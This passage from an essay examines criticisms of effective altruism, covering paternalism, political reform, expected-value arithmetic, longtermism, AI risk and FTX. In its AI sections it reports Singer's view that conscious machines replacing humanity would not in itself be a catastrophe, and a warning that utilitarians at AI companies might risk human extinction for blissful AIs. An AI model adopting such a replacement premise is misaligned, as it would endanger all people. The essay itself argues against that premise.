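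Gabriel proposed that evaluators publish different advice for donors with different values. One list could give extra weight to the worst off, and another could leave out programmes that violate anyone's rights. GiveWell would have to stop recommending the same charities to every donor, but it could keep nearly all of its research.

### Experts and voters

Reich called effective altruists "unabashed technocrats" in a passage that Gunther quotes. He suspected that they would not choose democracy over rule by experts if they could design a society from scratch. Singer replied that Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, and his followers led the movement for democratic reform in Britain, because democracy helps align a government's interests with those of the people it governs. Singer did not know how many effective altruists also value democracy for its own sake.

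This shows that utilitarians can be good democrats, but Reich had asked whether they would attach any *independent* value to democracy. Someone who values it only for its results has to give it up wherever experts would do better. Experts would probably do better at choosing charities, and Gabriel agreed that a popular vote would be a poor guide to which aid organisations work.

People who live with the experts' choices can't remove the experts. In *Philanthropy and the All-Affected Principle*, Saunders-Hastings and Reich consider the idea that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. One of their examples is an AIDS programme funded by the Gates Foundation. By 2005 deaths from AIDS had fallen significantly, but over the same period more mothers and children died. Critics worried that the foundation's higher salaries had drawn doctors away from primary care. A pregnant woman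 whose clinic had lost its doctor could not vote against the foundation, whereas a health minister who made the same mistake might face an election. Governments have less of this advantage in countries where elections are not free.

*The Effective Altruist's Political Problem* (Lechterman 2020) describes a partial solution from Reich's later work, in which foundations try out social programmes and then submit them for public approval. Deworm the World comes fairly close to this because it supports programmes that governments run and could take over, unlike a charity that expects to run its own clinics indefinitely.

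### Asking the poor

Deaton asked why nobody had checked whether the world's poor wanted to be the objects of effective altruism. He pointed to Gallup and Afrobarometer polls showing that Africans have other priorities. The polls are weaker evidence than he suggests, because a person can think that jobs are the country's biggest problem and still want a mosquito net.

Rubenstein thought effective altruism's use of evidence made it far better than appeals based on celebrities or photogenic victims. But she objected that a movement against poverty was excluding the poor from its membership, contrary to the old slogan of social movements, "Nothing About Us Without Us." As Singer uses the word, an altruist helps people other than family and friends, so a poor woman who spends all her time and money lifting her own community out of poverty doesn't qualify. Rubenstein also disliked Singer's comparison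 of donors to people who rescue strangers from a burning building, because it portrays the poor as passive and leaves out what rich people have done to cause poverty and how they benefit from it.

Anthony Kalulu, a farmer working against poverty in Uganda's Busoga region, has a complaint of this kind. Everything Is Horrible's *Effective Altruism Is Neither Effective Nor Altruistic* reports that he contacted a hundred effective altruists and that they refused him even a tweet. This is one man's account, and any grant-maker has to turn most people down. But a small local project can seldom pay for the evidence that would persuade an evaluator, so it is likely to fail an evaluation whether or not it works.

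Singer was puzzled by Deaton's charge. GiveDirectly gives people money, he said, and nobody has to take it or is told how to spend it. He also quoted Saunders-Hastings, who had conceded that most of the recommended health charities don't force donors to choose between people's welfare and their choices. GiveDirectly is a good answer to the charge of paternalism, but only for cash transfers. A family offered a bed net can refuse it but can't ask for the money instead. GiveWell also estimates that its other programmes do much more good than cash for the same money, with deworming in parts of Nigeria doing at least eleven times as much. A donor who believes that figure and gives cash anyway, out of respect for people's choices, gives up more than nine-tenths of the good. Singer said that where donors can't avoid this trade-off, the answer should depend on the terms of each case. Most people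 would probably choose the deworming pills at eleven to one, but many might not at two to one.

Saunders-Hastings (2019) argued in *Benevolent giving and the problem of paternalism* that donors risk failing to respect other people as equals if they act as though entitled to pursue their own idea of the good as far as they can. She argued that donors should at least consider how their giving affects their relations with recipients, because those relations affect welfare too. If the relations also matter in themselves, donors have to weigh them against welfare.

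Lechterman went further, arguing that donors dominate recipients when they can withdraw something important at will, for example because new research favours another charity. GiveWell's plan to stop funding deworming in Kenya after 2027 may well be right, but it fits his description because GiveWell doesn't need anyone in Kenya to agree to it.

Lechterman also cites *Voices of the Poor*, an interview survey of 60,000 people in 50 countries. People in severe need tended to describe powerlessness, shame and humiliation as their chief concerns, more than pain or discomfort. He infers that many would accept a shorter and poorer life to be free of some kinds of domination. The interviews don't support so strong a conclusion. Someone can say that humiliation is the worst part of being poor without being willing to give up a bed net to avoid it, and the resentment he reports was against local authorities,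 not foreign charities.

Gabriel's example of a village water system is more useful to a donor. Contractors would build a better system than the villagers could, but villagers who build it themselves may look after it for longer and learn skills for the next project. An evaluator who inspects the pipes when the work ends will prefer the contractors, but might change their mind after ten years. Even a strict utilitarian should accept these possible long-term benefits as a reason to involve the villagers.

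### Washington, jobs and firms

When Deaton's students at Princeton asked him how to relieve suffering, he told them to go to Washington or London. There they could oppose the arms trade, tariffs that hurt African farmers, and trade deals that benefit only pharmaceutical companies. They could also press for more research on tropical diseases. Otherwise, he said, they should move to Africa, become citizens and share the fate of the people they wanted to help.

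The potential gains from political reform are very large. Gabriel cites estimates that trade barriers cost people in the poorest countries about $100 billion a year and that illicit financial flows cost them another $25 billion. Lechterman adds that China's agricultural reforms are credited with lifting 800 million people out of poverty. But the Chinese government carried out those reforms, so although they show how much good reform can do, they don't show whether a foreign donor's funding could have brought it about.

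Leila Janah, who founded Samasource to bring paid work to poor people, wanted donors to create jobs. In her 2018 Stanford eCorner talk, *Challenging the Charity Model*, she said that rich countries had sent a trillion dollars of aid to sub-Saharan Africa in 60 years while the real incomes of its poorest people stayed flat. If the region's population averaged 550 million over that time, the aid came to only about $30 a person a year. Incomes also don't measure the lives that vaccines and nets saved. According to a reader's notes on the blog Knowledge Should Be Free, her forum response made the better argument that governments can tax living wages and spend the money on public services, which may in turn increase trust in the state. Few charities can offer that, and it would ease Acemoglu's worry that outsiders weaken governments by doing their work.

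András Miklós thought that firms need separate principles because they can do much more harm than individuals. Knowledge Should Be Free's notes, *Forum Response* (2021), summarise his examples. A pharmaceutical company can cut the price of a life-saving drug, which no employee could do alone. A company could also open a sweatshop in a poor country and leave people there better off, though most people would still call it immoral. A consistent effective altruist should agree with them if the company could afford safer conditions, because the standard is the most good the owner can do, not just more good than opening no factory.

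In Gabriel's harder version of the sweatshop case, campaigners ask a donor to help them win a safety law that would prevent deaths but also reduce the number of jobs. He believed that most effective altruists would refuse, even if they had nothing else to spend the money on. But someone who thinks workers have a right to basic safety would not accept the maiming of a few workers so that many can earn wages.

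### One chance in five thousand

Singer gave the same answer to all the critics who thought effective altruists neglected systemic change, meaning reform of the laws, institutions or economic arrangements that cause harm. He admitted that nobody can test large-scale reform in a randomized trial, but said effective altruists will try to estimate its chance of doing good and will work for it if its expected value is higher than that of more limited programmes. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

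For example, imagine a donor with $1 million. At $5,000 a life, nets would save 200 people. The alternative is a campaign that would save a million people if it succeeded. The campaign is the better choice if

increase in the chance of success × 1,000,000 > 200

so the money has to raise the chance of success by more than 1 in 5,000. What matters is the increase. A campaign that is already likely to win may be a poor use of the money, and a long shot may be a good one.

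No trial will detect a 1 in 5,000 change in the campaign's chance of success. A donor could try to estimate it from the campaign's total budget. Suppose the campaign needs $1 billion, has no chance without it, and every million raises the chance equally. Each million then saves 100 people on average if the campaign's overall chance is 10 per cent, which is fewer than nets would save, and 300 if it is 30 per cent, which is more. The two options are equal at 20 per cent, and well-informed people could easily put the chance above or below that. The donor also has to subtract the harm the reform might do if it goes wrong.

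The calculation that Singer promises is possible, but it mostly reflects somebody's political judgement. This is awkward for effective altruism, which asks donors to trust evidence instead of opinions. The movement will ignore political reform if it insists on trials, but if it accepts guesses, it needs a reason to prefer its own to those of Acemoglu, who studied political institutions professionally.

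Singer's main example of effective advocacy was Oxfam's campaign to persuade Ghana's government to spend oil revenue on small farmers. He compared the cost of the campaign with the increase in farm spending and estimated a one-year return of 580 per cent. This calculation credits Oxfam with the whole increase, some of which might have happened anyway, and ignores what the government would otherwise have bought with the money. Lechterman mainly objected that Oxfam succeeded because it had spent decades building expertise and local partnerships, and had lost other campaigns along the way. Donors who had demanded a good return from each campaign would never have paid for those decades of work. He cited research by the political scientist Steven Teles, who argued that American conservatives came to dominate the public agenda partly because their funders built up organisations for the long term,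 while liberal funders worried about measurable results.

Gabriel found a similar problem in the promise to switch strategies. Campaigners against slavery and for civil rights kept going when their chances looked poor, which helped them learn, win trust and be ready when an opportunity came. Effective altruists are supposed to change causes when the evidence changes, so they may give up too early. They could avoid this by funding committed campaigners while remaining uncommitted themselves, provided they don't reconsider the grant every year.

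Singer also argued that when nobody knows the root causes of poverty, or nobody can change them, treating the symptoms is the best anyone can do. Saving lives and preserving sight, he wrote, is "not bad for Band-Aids." Crooked Timber's *Wenar on why you shouldn’t try to help poor people* (2024) goes a little further, calling aid the least bad option until the system changes and seeing no reason not to pursue both aid and reform. A whole movement can do both, but each donor still has to decide where the next dollar goes. Deaton's advice that students build careers in Washington is little help to a nurse deciding where to give $1,000.

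### The principle and the movement

Ben Kuhn, an effective altruist, thought Singer's central reply missed the point. In *The Slippery Utilitarian*, Kuhn agreed that pointing to a better strategy can't refute the principle of doing the most good. But he argued that effective altruism is also a group of people who nearly agree on what the principle implies, and that they can be wrong. The critics were saying that this group had overlooked promising strategies. Kuhn thought Singer needed to explain why those strategies were worse than the movement's own or admit that the movement had made a mistake.

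The economist Eva Vivalt took nearly the opposite view in *In defense of effective altruism*. She thought many of the criticisms were valid, but only against particular charities and methods that effective altruism does not require. She knew many effective altruists who had fought for same-sex marriage. She added that an effective altruist might do nothing at all if the best thing they could do were to mind their own business. Kuhn commented under her post that the community and the abstract argument are hard to separate in practice.

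Kuhn was right about this. A principle compatible with doing nothing can't require anyone to buy nets. Vivalt's defence also proves too much, because if the movement's mistakes don't count against effective altruism, then the hundred lives that Matt Wage hoped to save don't count in its favour. Crary (2024), a philosopher who opposes the movement, makes a related point about its vocabulary. Everyone is for reason and evidence, but effective altruists use these words to mean something much more technical: combining randomized trials or similar methods with the measures of welfare economics.

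So the test of Singer's reply is what the movement chose to do. In a comment on Kuhn's post, Luke Muehlhauser noted that Open Philanthropy had programmes on criminal justice, immigration and macroeconomic policy that were just getting started. It also wanted to study structural reforms that would reduce global poverty, but did not yet have the staff. Effective altruists were therefore entering politics in 2015, but not yet on the issue that Deaton and Acemoglu had raised. They were also willing to use evidence other than trials. Gabriel notes that Open Philanthropy judged campaigning for American prison reform to be cost-effective on the basis of natural experiments, in which researchers compare places or people that happened to get different policies. GiveWell changed less, and as late as 2018, according to Lechterman, all of its top charities still depended largely on evidence from trials.

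Effective altruism has far more money now than it did in 2015. Six aligned grant-makers gave away $1.25 billion in 2025, according to Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism*. That total covers every cause, so it doesn't show how far the funders followed the critics' advice to support political reform.

### Private money in politics

More political spending would satisfy Deaton but might alarm Reich. Lechterman's example is American school reform, where the Gates, Broad and Walton foundations spent nearly two decades promoting competition and performance-based evaluation. In surveys, ordinary Americans supported these policies much less than the wealthy did, but opponents had far less money than the foundations. Effective altruists who campaign in poor countries would have an even greater advantage over their opponents, who would have to live with the results.

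Rubenstein wanted a database of effective social movements, especially in poor countries, so that donors could support people already campaigning for themselves. This avoids some of the problems above. Lechterman likes the general approach but warns that foreign money can make a local movement look illegitimate, and that local elites often take over projects designed to empower the poor. He also suggests donors could limit themselves to opposing other powerful outsiders, such as tobacco companies marketing cigarettes in developing countries.

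Deaton's advice raises fewer problems of this kind than a foreign donor's campaign would. An American who lobbies Congress against a tariff is trying to change what her own government does to other people, and she has one vote like everyone else. Students who followed his suggestion to move to Africa and become citizens would have to live under whatever reforms they won. People could do either without a rich donor, but it would take much more commitment than giving 10 per cent of a salary.

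## How the disputes returned over longtermism and AI risk

By the early 2020s, many of effective altruism's critics were arguing about human extinction and artificial intelligence instead of mosquito nets. Little in the forum pointed to this change. Deaton, Acemoglu and Rubenstein did not mention AI or extinction in their responses, and neither did Singer in his reply.

Some effective altruists were already discussing longtermism and AI risk. In a recorded conversation with Luke Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky (2014), who worked on the dangers of AI, Karnofsky said he was interested in global catastrophic risks, not specifically existential ones. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. A global catastrophe could kill a great many people but leave survivors to rebuild.

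### Singer, Srinivasan and Rubenstein on AI

Singer wrote about AI in 2015, in *The Most Good You Can Do*. Stafforini cites page 176 of the book for the passage, but elsewhere lists it under the Boston Review essay. The book is almost certainly the source, because the passage refers to an earlier discussion of the Oxford philosophers Derek Parfit and Nick Bostrom.

Singer wrote that the evolution of human intelligence was bad for chimpanzees but good for humans. If conscious machines replaced humans, that would not in itself be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Even if the machines killed everyone alive, those deaths would be a very small part of the loss that Parfit and Bostrom feared, which is mostly of future lives that would never be lived. Singer thought the danger depended less on whether AI is friendly to humans than on whether it promotes the wellbeing of all sentient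 beings, including itself.

In an interview about the book, he said he could see how to reduce the risk from asteroids, by finding the ones on course for Earth and deflecting them. But he found it very hard to see what anyone could do at that stage about a takeover by AI.

The philosopher Amia Srinivasan reviewed MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* for the London Review of Books that September. She cited the journalist Dylan Matthews, who had reported that existential risk dominated much of an effective altruist conference at Google's headquarters. She was not surprised that the movement was popular in Silicon Valley, where it assured people that their work mattered enormously. She described the movement's favoured solution as spending more on AI research. Her description did not distinguish research to make AI safe from research to make it powerful, a distinction that mattered more once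 effective altruists worked at companies doing both.

In *The Lessons of Effective Altruism*, Rubenstein (2016) listed preventing a "robot apocalypse", a phrase she borrowed from Srinivasan, among the movement's "more exotic causes", along with slowing human ageing and blowing up asteroids. Most of her review was still about poverty.

### The longtermist sum

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Its supporters argue that future people matter as much as present ones, that there could be vast numbers of them, and that people alive now can affect whether they exist and how well they live. They then apply the same expected-value reasoning that Singer applied to political reform.

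Take the donor whose $1 million would save 200 people with nets. A project that makes extinction less likely does more good if

reduction in risk × lives at stake > 200

The result depends heavily on how many lives are at stake. Oxford Political Review (2019) quotes a claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth over a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. That implies at least 10¹⁶ (ten thousand trillion) future lives. Srinivasan cites Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵², which assumes that people will travel between the stars and upload their minds to computers.

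| Lives at stake | Reduction in risk worth as much as 200 lives |
|---|---|
| 8 billion people alive now | 1 in 40 million |
| 100 billion (a thousand years at 100 million births a year) | 1 in 500 million |
| 10¹⁶ | 1 in 50 trillion |
| 10⁵² | 1 in 5 × 10⁴⁹ |

Srinivasan supposes that the largest estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, and that a donor reduces the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. She writes that this would still be a hundred billion times better than saving a billion people. Those figures in fact give a multiple of 10²¹, ten billion times larger than hers. The error doesn't change the conclusion, which is a good reason to distrust the method, because a number that can be wrong by a factor of ten billion without affecting a decision isn't helping anyone make it.

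The first row does not depend on guesses about the distant future. At that rate, a field that spends $1 billion has to reduce the risk by 1 in 40,000. If AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, the field would have to remove one four-hundredth of the danger. People can reasonably disagree about whether it could, but the argument no longer depends on a vanishingly small chance.

### Singer's reservations

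Singer returned to the subject in a 2021 newspaper column, *The hinge of history*. Karnofsky, by then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had argued that humanity might begin to populate the galaxy this century, and Parfit had written that "we live during the hinge of history." Singer (2021) granted that this could be true, but he agreed with the philosopher Émile Torres that a focus on extinction can make every other problem seem almost insignificant and can justify almost anything that makes survival more likely. He did not accuse any living longtermist of condoning atrocities, but he pointed out that Marx never imagined the terror that Lenin and Stalin would justify in the name of communism.

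Singer advised reducing the risk of extinction in ways that also help people now and in the near future. He argued that if this is the hinge of history, helping people escape poverty and get an education is as likely to improve the outcome as almost anything else, and that it will have done good even if this isn't. The Prindle Institute (2022) largely agreed, and thought his approach also answered the charge that longtermism leads to fanaticism.

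The second half of the argument is sound, and MacAskill had already argued in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) that the hinge claim is false. The first half is much weaker. Schools and clinics may well produce wiser governments eventually, but Singer gave no reason to think they reduce the danger from engineered viruses or AI as much as work aimed directly at those dangers does. A longtermist who thinks $1 million of safety research cuts the risk by 1 in a million would want to know why $1 million of schooling should do the same.

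Singer also had a tactical worry. According to 80,000 Hours' *Peter Singer on being provocative, EA, how his moral views have changed*, he respected work on the long-term future and wanted it to continue, but worried that the movement might become best known for its concern with extinction, which he suspected appeals to far fewer people than poverty or animal suffering does. He has remained interested in the subject. The Center for the Study of Bioethics (2024) announced his column on a conference about existential risks, and Faggella interviewed him in *Optimizing the Future for Joy, and the Exploration of the Good*, part of a series about what kind of intelligence should follow humanity.

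### From trials to guesses

In 2015 the critics complained that effective altruists relied too much on randomized trials, whereas the later complaint is that they rely too much on guesses. Chugg, in *What we don't owe the future*, contrasts Singer's case for helping the poor with longtermists who, in his view, offer nothing concrete. Srinivasan had made a similar point about MacAskill's estimate that an Oxford student had a one in thirty chance of entering Parliament and that the expected value of her trying was £8 million. Srinivasan thought that such calculations become less useful as the figures become less certain, and that people can easily use them to reach the answer they already wanted.

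The turn to longtermism and AI risk was partly what the critics had asked for in 2015. They wanted donors to look beyond what trials can measure, and Singer promised that effective altruists would. Rubenstein agreed in 2016 that the movement could prefer long shots to sure bets without contradicting itself, if the long shots did more good. She was thinking of political advocacy, but the same reasoning allows a donor to fund work on AI.

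GiveWell had already warned about such estimates in 2011, in a blog post that Rubenstein cites, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. Suppose experience suggests that a charity does about 1 unit of good per dollar, give or take 1. Somebody then estimates that a new charity does 1,000 units, but this figure could easily be off by 1,000. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, a donor should weight each figure by one over the square of its uncertainty:

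best estimate = (1 × 1 + 1,000 × 0.000001) ÷ (1 + 0.000001) ≈ 1.001

The spectacular estimate is so unreliable that it has almost no effect. A longtermist can reply that the amount of good charities do doesn't follow a bell curve. If a few projects do thousands of times more good than the rest, a high estimate deserves more weight. Effective altruists have always said that charities differ enormously in how much good they do. So the two sides disagree about how common extraordinary opportunities are, and there is little evidence on that outside global health.

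Donors can also discover mistakes in poverty programmes more easily. GiveWell, for example, lost confidence in deworming as worms became rarer and the evidence changed. Researchers can test whether a safety method works on today's AI systems, but nobody can measure whether a grant prevented extinction. Deaton's complaint that the evidence is "nearly always in dispute" applies more to AI risk than to mosquito nets.

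### Who decides about AI

Acemoglu had worried in the forum that the movement's narrow focus would divert public attention from the political causes of growth. He made a similar argument about AI in a 2021 *Washington Post* article, *The AI we should fear is already here*, saying that fears of a future superintelligence distracted people from what AI was already doing to jobs and democracy. The blogger Scott Alexander, who is sympathetic to effective altruism, replied that present harm is not evidence against greater harm later. Alexander was right about the logic, and the rapid progress of AI since then has made it harder to treat powerful systems as distant. Acemoglu's better point, about attention, depends on whether worrying about extinction makes people worry less about jobs. It may do the opposite if both worries lead them to support regulation.

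Reich extended his suspicion of technocrats to the technology industry. In *System Error* (2021), he and his Stanford colleagues Mehran Sahami and Jeremy Weinstein criticised engineers' habit of optimising whatever they can measure, and wanted democratic governments to set the goals. Saunders-Hastings and Reich had applied to philanthropy the principle that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. By that principle, everyone has a claim to be heard about a company's AI if it could kill everyone.

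In 2015, Singer answered Reich that democracy aligns a government's interests with those of the people it governs. This answer works less well for longtermists, because people who don't yet exist can't vote. If voters neglect their great-grandchildren, someone who values democracy only for its results has a reason to bypass them that donors of bed nets didn't have. Reich's objection is therefore stronger against longtermists than against the donors he had in mind.

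The criticism is weaker in another respect. Foreign donors who fund a clinic don't suffer if it fails, but donors who fund AI safety would die in an AI catastrophe along with everyone else. This gives them a reason to be careful, but it doesn't make them neutral, since some may also profit from the companies they want governments to regulate.

Funding to reduce extreme AI risk has grown into what *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* (Campos and Schiff) describes as a philanthropic ecosystem. By 2026 some of the objections to effective altruist influence came from people who wanted stronger action against AI. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams 2026) argued that humanists should lead the opposition to AI because effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies and too ready to let AI take over from humanity. This is nearly the reverse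 of Rubenstein's complaint in 2015 that a movement against poverty excluded the poor, since Williams objected that a movement against a dangerous industry included too many people close to it.

Closeness to a company can also be useful, because people inside it can learn things that outsiders can't and may be able to stop a bad decision. But they have salaries, shares and friendships to lose, so their judgement that it is better to stay needs some outside check.

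### Whose values

Gabriel, who later worked at the AI company DeepMind, applied value pluralism to machines in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He asked which values an AI system should follow when people disagree about morality. He proposed looking for fair principles that people with different beliefs could endorse, rather than trying to find the one true moral theory and build it in.

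Singer considers an AI safe if it promotes the wellbeing of all sentient beings, a test that comes from one of the theories people disagree about. A machine could pass this test while replacing humanity with something happier. Very few people would endorse a principle that allowed this, so Singer's would fail Gabriel's test.

Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warned that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. The passage on page 176 contains the premise they would need, but it doesn't justify the gamble, and a utilitarian has a strong reason to refuse it. If a civilisation could last ten billion years, waiting a century loses only one part in a hundred million of that time. The wait is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a good outcome by more than about that much, for example by giving researchers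 time to find out whether machines feel anything. This argument is reassuring only if every utilitarian in the industry can be trusted to reason this patiently while competitors are hurrying.

Gabriel's worry about the worst off has also returned on a larger scale. Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, called longtermists shockingly dismissive of hazards that could kill huge numbers of people without threatening the species. Longtermists could come to dismiss such hazards by comparing the expected number of lives saved. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, preventing a million deaths today is worth no more than cutting the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 billion. Someone who thinks that justice matters in itself can reject this trade-off, just as Gabriel's donor could choose the rural widows over the men in the city. But longtermists can also appeal to justice, because future people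 have no money, votes or lawyers and are among the easiest groups to overlook.

### Earning to give after FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried followed Matt Wage's plan on a far larger scale. Torres (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that he had lunch with MacAskill in 2012 and that MacAskill became his moral adviser. Bankman-Fried worked for a trading firm, founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and became one of the movement's largest donors. FTX collapsed in November 2022 after his own trading firm used billions of dollars of FTX customers' deposits. A New York jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

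Singer had ruled out breaking the law in order to give, so Bankman-Fried did not follow the essay's advice. His attitude to risk, however, was closer to the movement's own reasoning. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered him an imaginary game with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it, and he was willing to keep playing. Each round raises the expected value by 2 per cent, so expected value alone gives no reason to stop, even though the chance that anything is left after ten rounds is about 1 in 840.

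Mounk, in *The Problem with Effective Altruism*, traces the trouble to the more ordinary habit of treating every obligation as something to calculate. He retells a story, which he suspects is exaggerated or invented, about a student who didn't return a borrowed toaster because he had "run the numbers" and concluded he could do more good by working on his thesis. Someone with this habit may well treat a customer's deposit the same way.

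The movement had already begun to move away from earning to give. In July 2015, the month of the forum, 80,000 Hours published a post by MacAskill saying that only a small proportion of people should earn to give long term. Srinivasan reported that MacAskill had also stopped recommending the parts of banking that he thought caused direct harm. He had once argued that somebody else would do the harm anyway, but there was good economic reason to think that people who go into banking increase the number of bankers. That weakens the best defence of Wage's job and was a concession to the kind of objection Acemoglu had raised.

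Acemoglu and Morey had asked what a lucrative career does to other people and to the person who pursues it, and both questions apply to Bankman-Fried. Neither raised the danger of a whole movement relying on one man's fortune. Crooked Timber's *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (2024) grants that GiveWell is a net benefit to the world but doubts that the movement is, partly because it "went all in" on Bankman-Fried. Rubenstein had proposed a fair standard in 2016, that a movement that cares about consequences should be judged by all of its effects, including unintended ones. By that standard, the effects on FTX's customers count, along with whatever good its donations did.

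Effective altruism's next fortune may come from AI itself. Torres, a hostile critic, calls Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, basically an effective altruist organisation. In September 2026 Torres predicted that Anthropic's sale of shares to the public would bring the movement billions of dollars. A gain of $10 billion would be eight times what the six aligned grant-makers gave away in 2025.

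Acemoglu's question about the effects of the job is much harder to answer for an engineer at an AI company than for an arbitrage trader. Suppose the engineer gives $10 million to buy bed nets and saves 2,000 people. If her work raises the chance of extinction by 1 in 4 million, the expected loss among people now alive is also 2,000, which cancels the good her donations did. If her work lowers that chance by the same amount, she has done twice as much good as her donations suggest. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so she can't find out whether her career does more good than harm.

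### Future people and very small chances

The forum's arguments about aid concerned people who exist or soon will. Whether it is bad that someone is never born is a different kind of question. On one view, extinction would be terrible for the 8 billion people who would die but would not wrong those who would never exist. On Parfit's and Bostrom's view, nearly all of the loss would be the future lives that never happen. Assuming 10¹⁶ future lives, preventing extinction is more than a million times as valuable on the second view as on the first. Neither a trial nor asking the people affected, as Deaton wanted, could help a donor choose between these views.

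The case for working on AI doesn't always depend on concern for future people. A 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths among people already alive. A donor who cares only about people alive today could still rank AI above malaria, if the money reduces the risk enough.

The forum also left open what to do about very small probabilities. Matthews had compared the argument for funding AI safety to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward and the victim pays because the chance that the stranger is honest isn't quite zero. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* objected that Yudkowsky, who devised the example, had presented it as an unsolved puzzle and not as a reason to pay, and that his research institute had long rejected such arguments.

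Oxford Political Review considers resisting Bostrom's conclusion by ignoring any chance below some threshold, but a threshold is difficult to apply to donations. A single gift of $1 million that cuts the risk by 1 in 40 million might fall below it, while a thousand such gifts, which together cut the risk by 1 in 40,000, might not. If each donor ignores the small chance, nobody funds a project that they would all support as a group. It makes more sense to apply the threshold to the whole effort.

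The effort could also backfire, for example if safety research helps companies build powerful systems sooner. Suppose $1 million has a 1 in 20 million chance of preventing extinction and a 1 in 30 million chance of causing it. The net reduction in risk is 1 in 60 million, which would save about 133 people alive today on average, while the nets would save 200. If the two chances were reversed, the donation would cause about 133 deaths on average, and no one yet has the evidence to tell which case is true.
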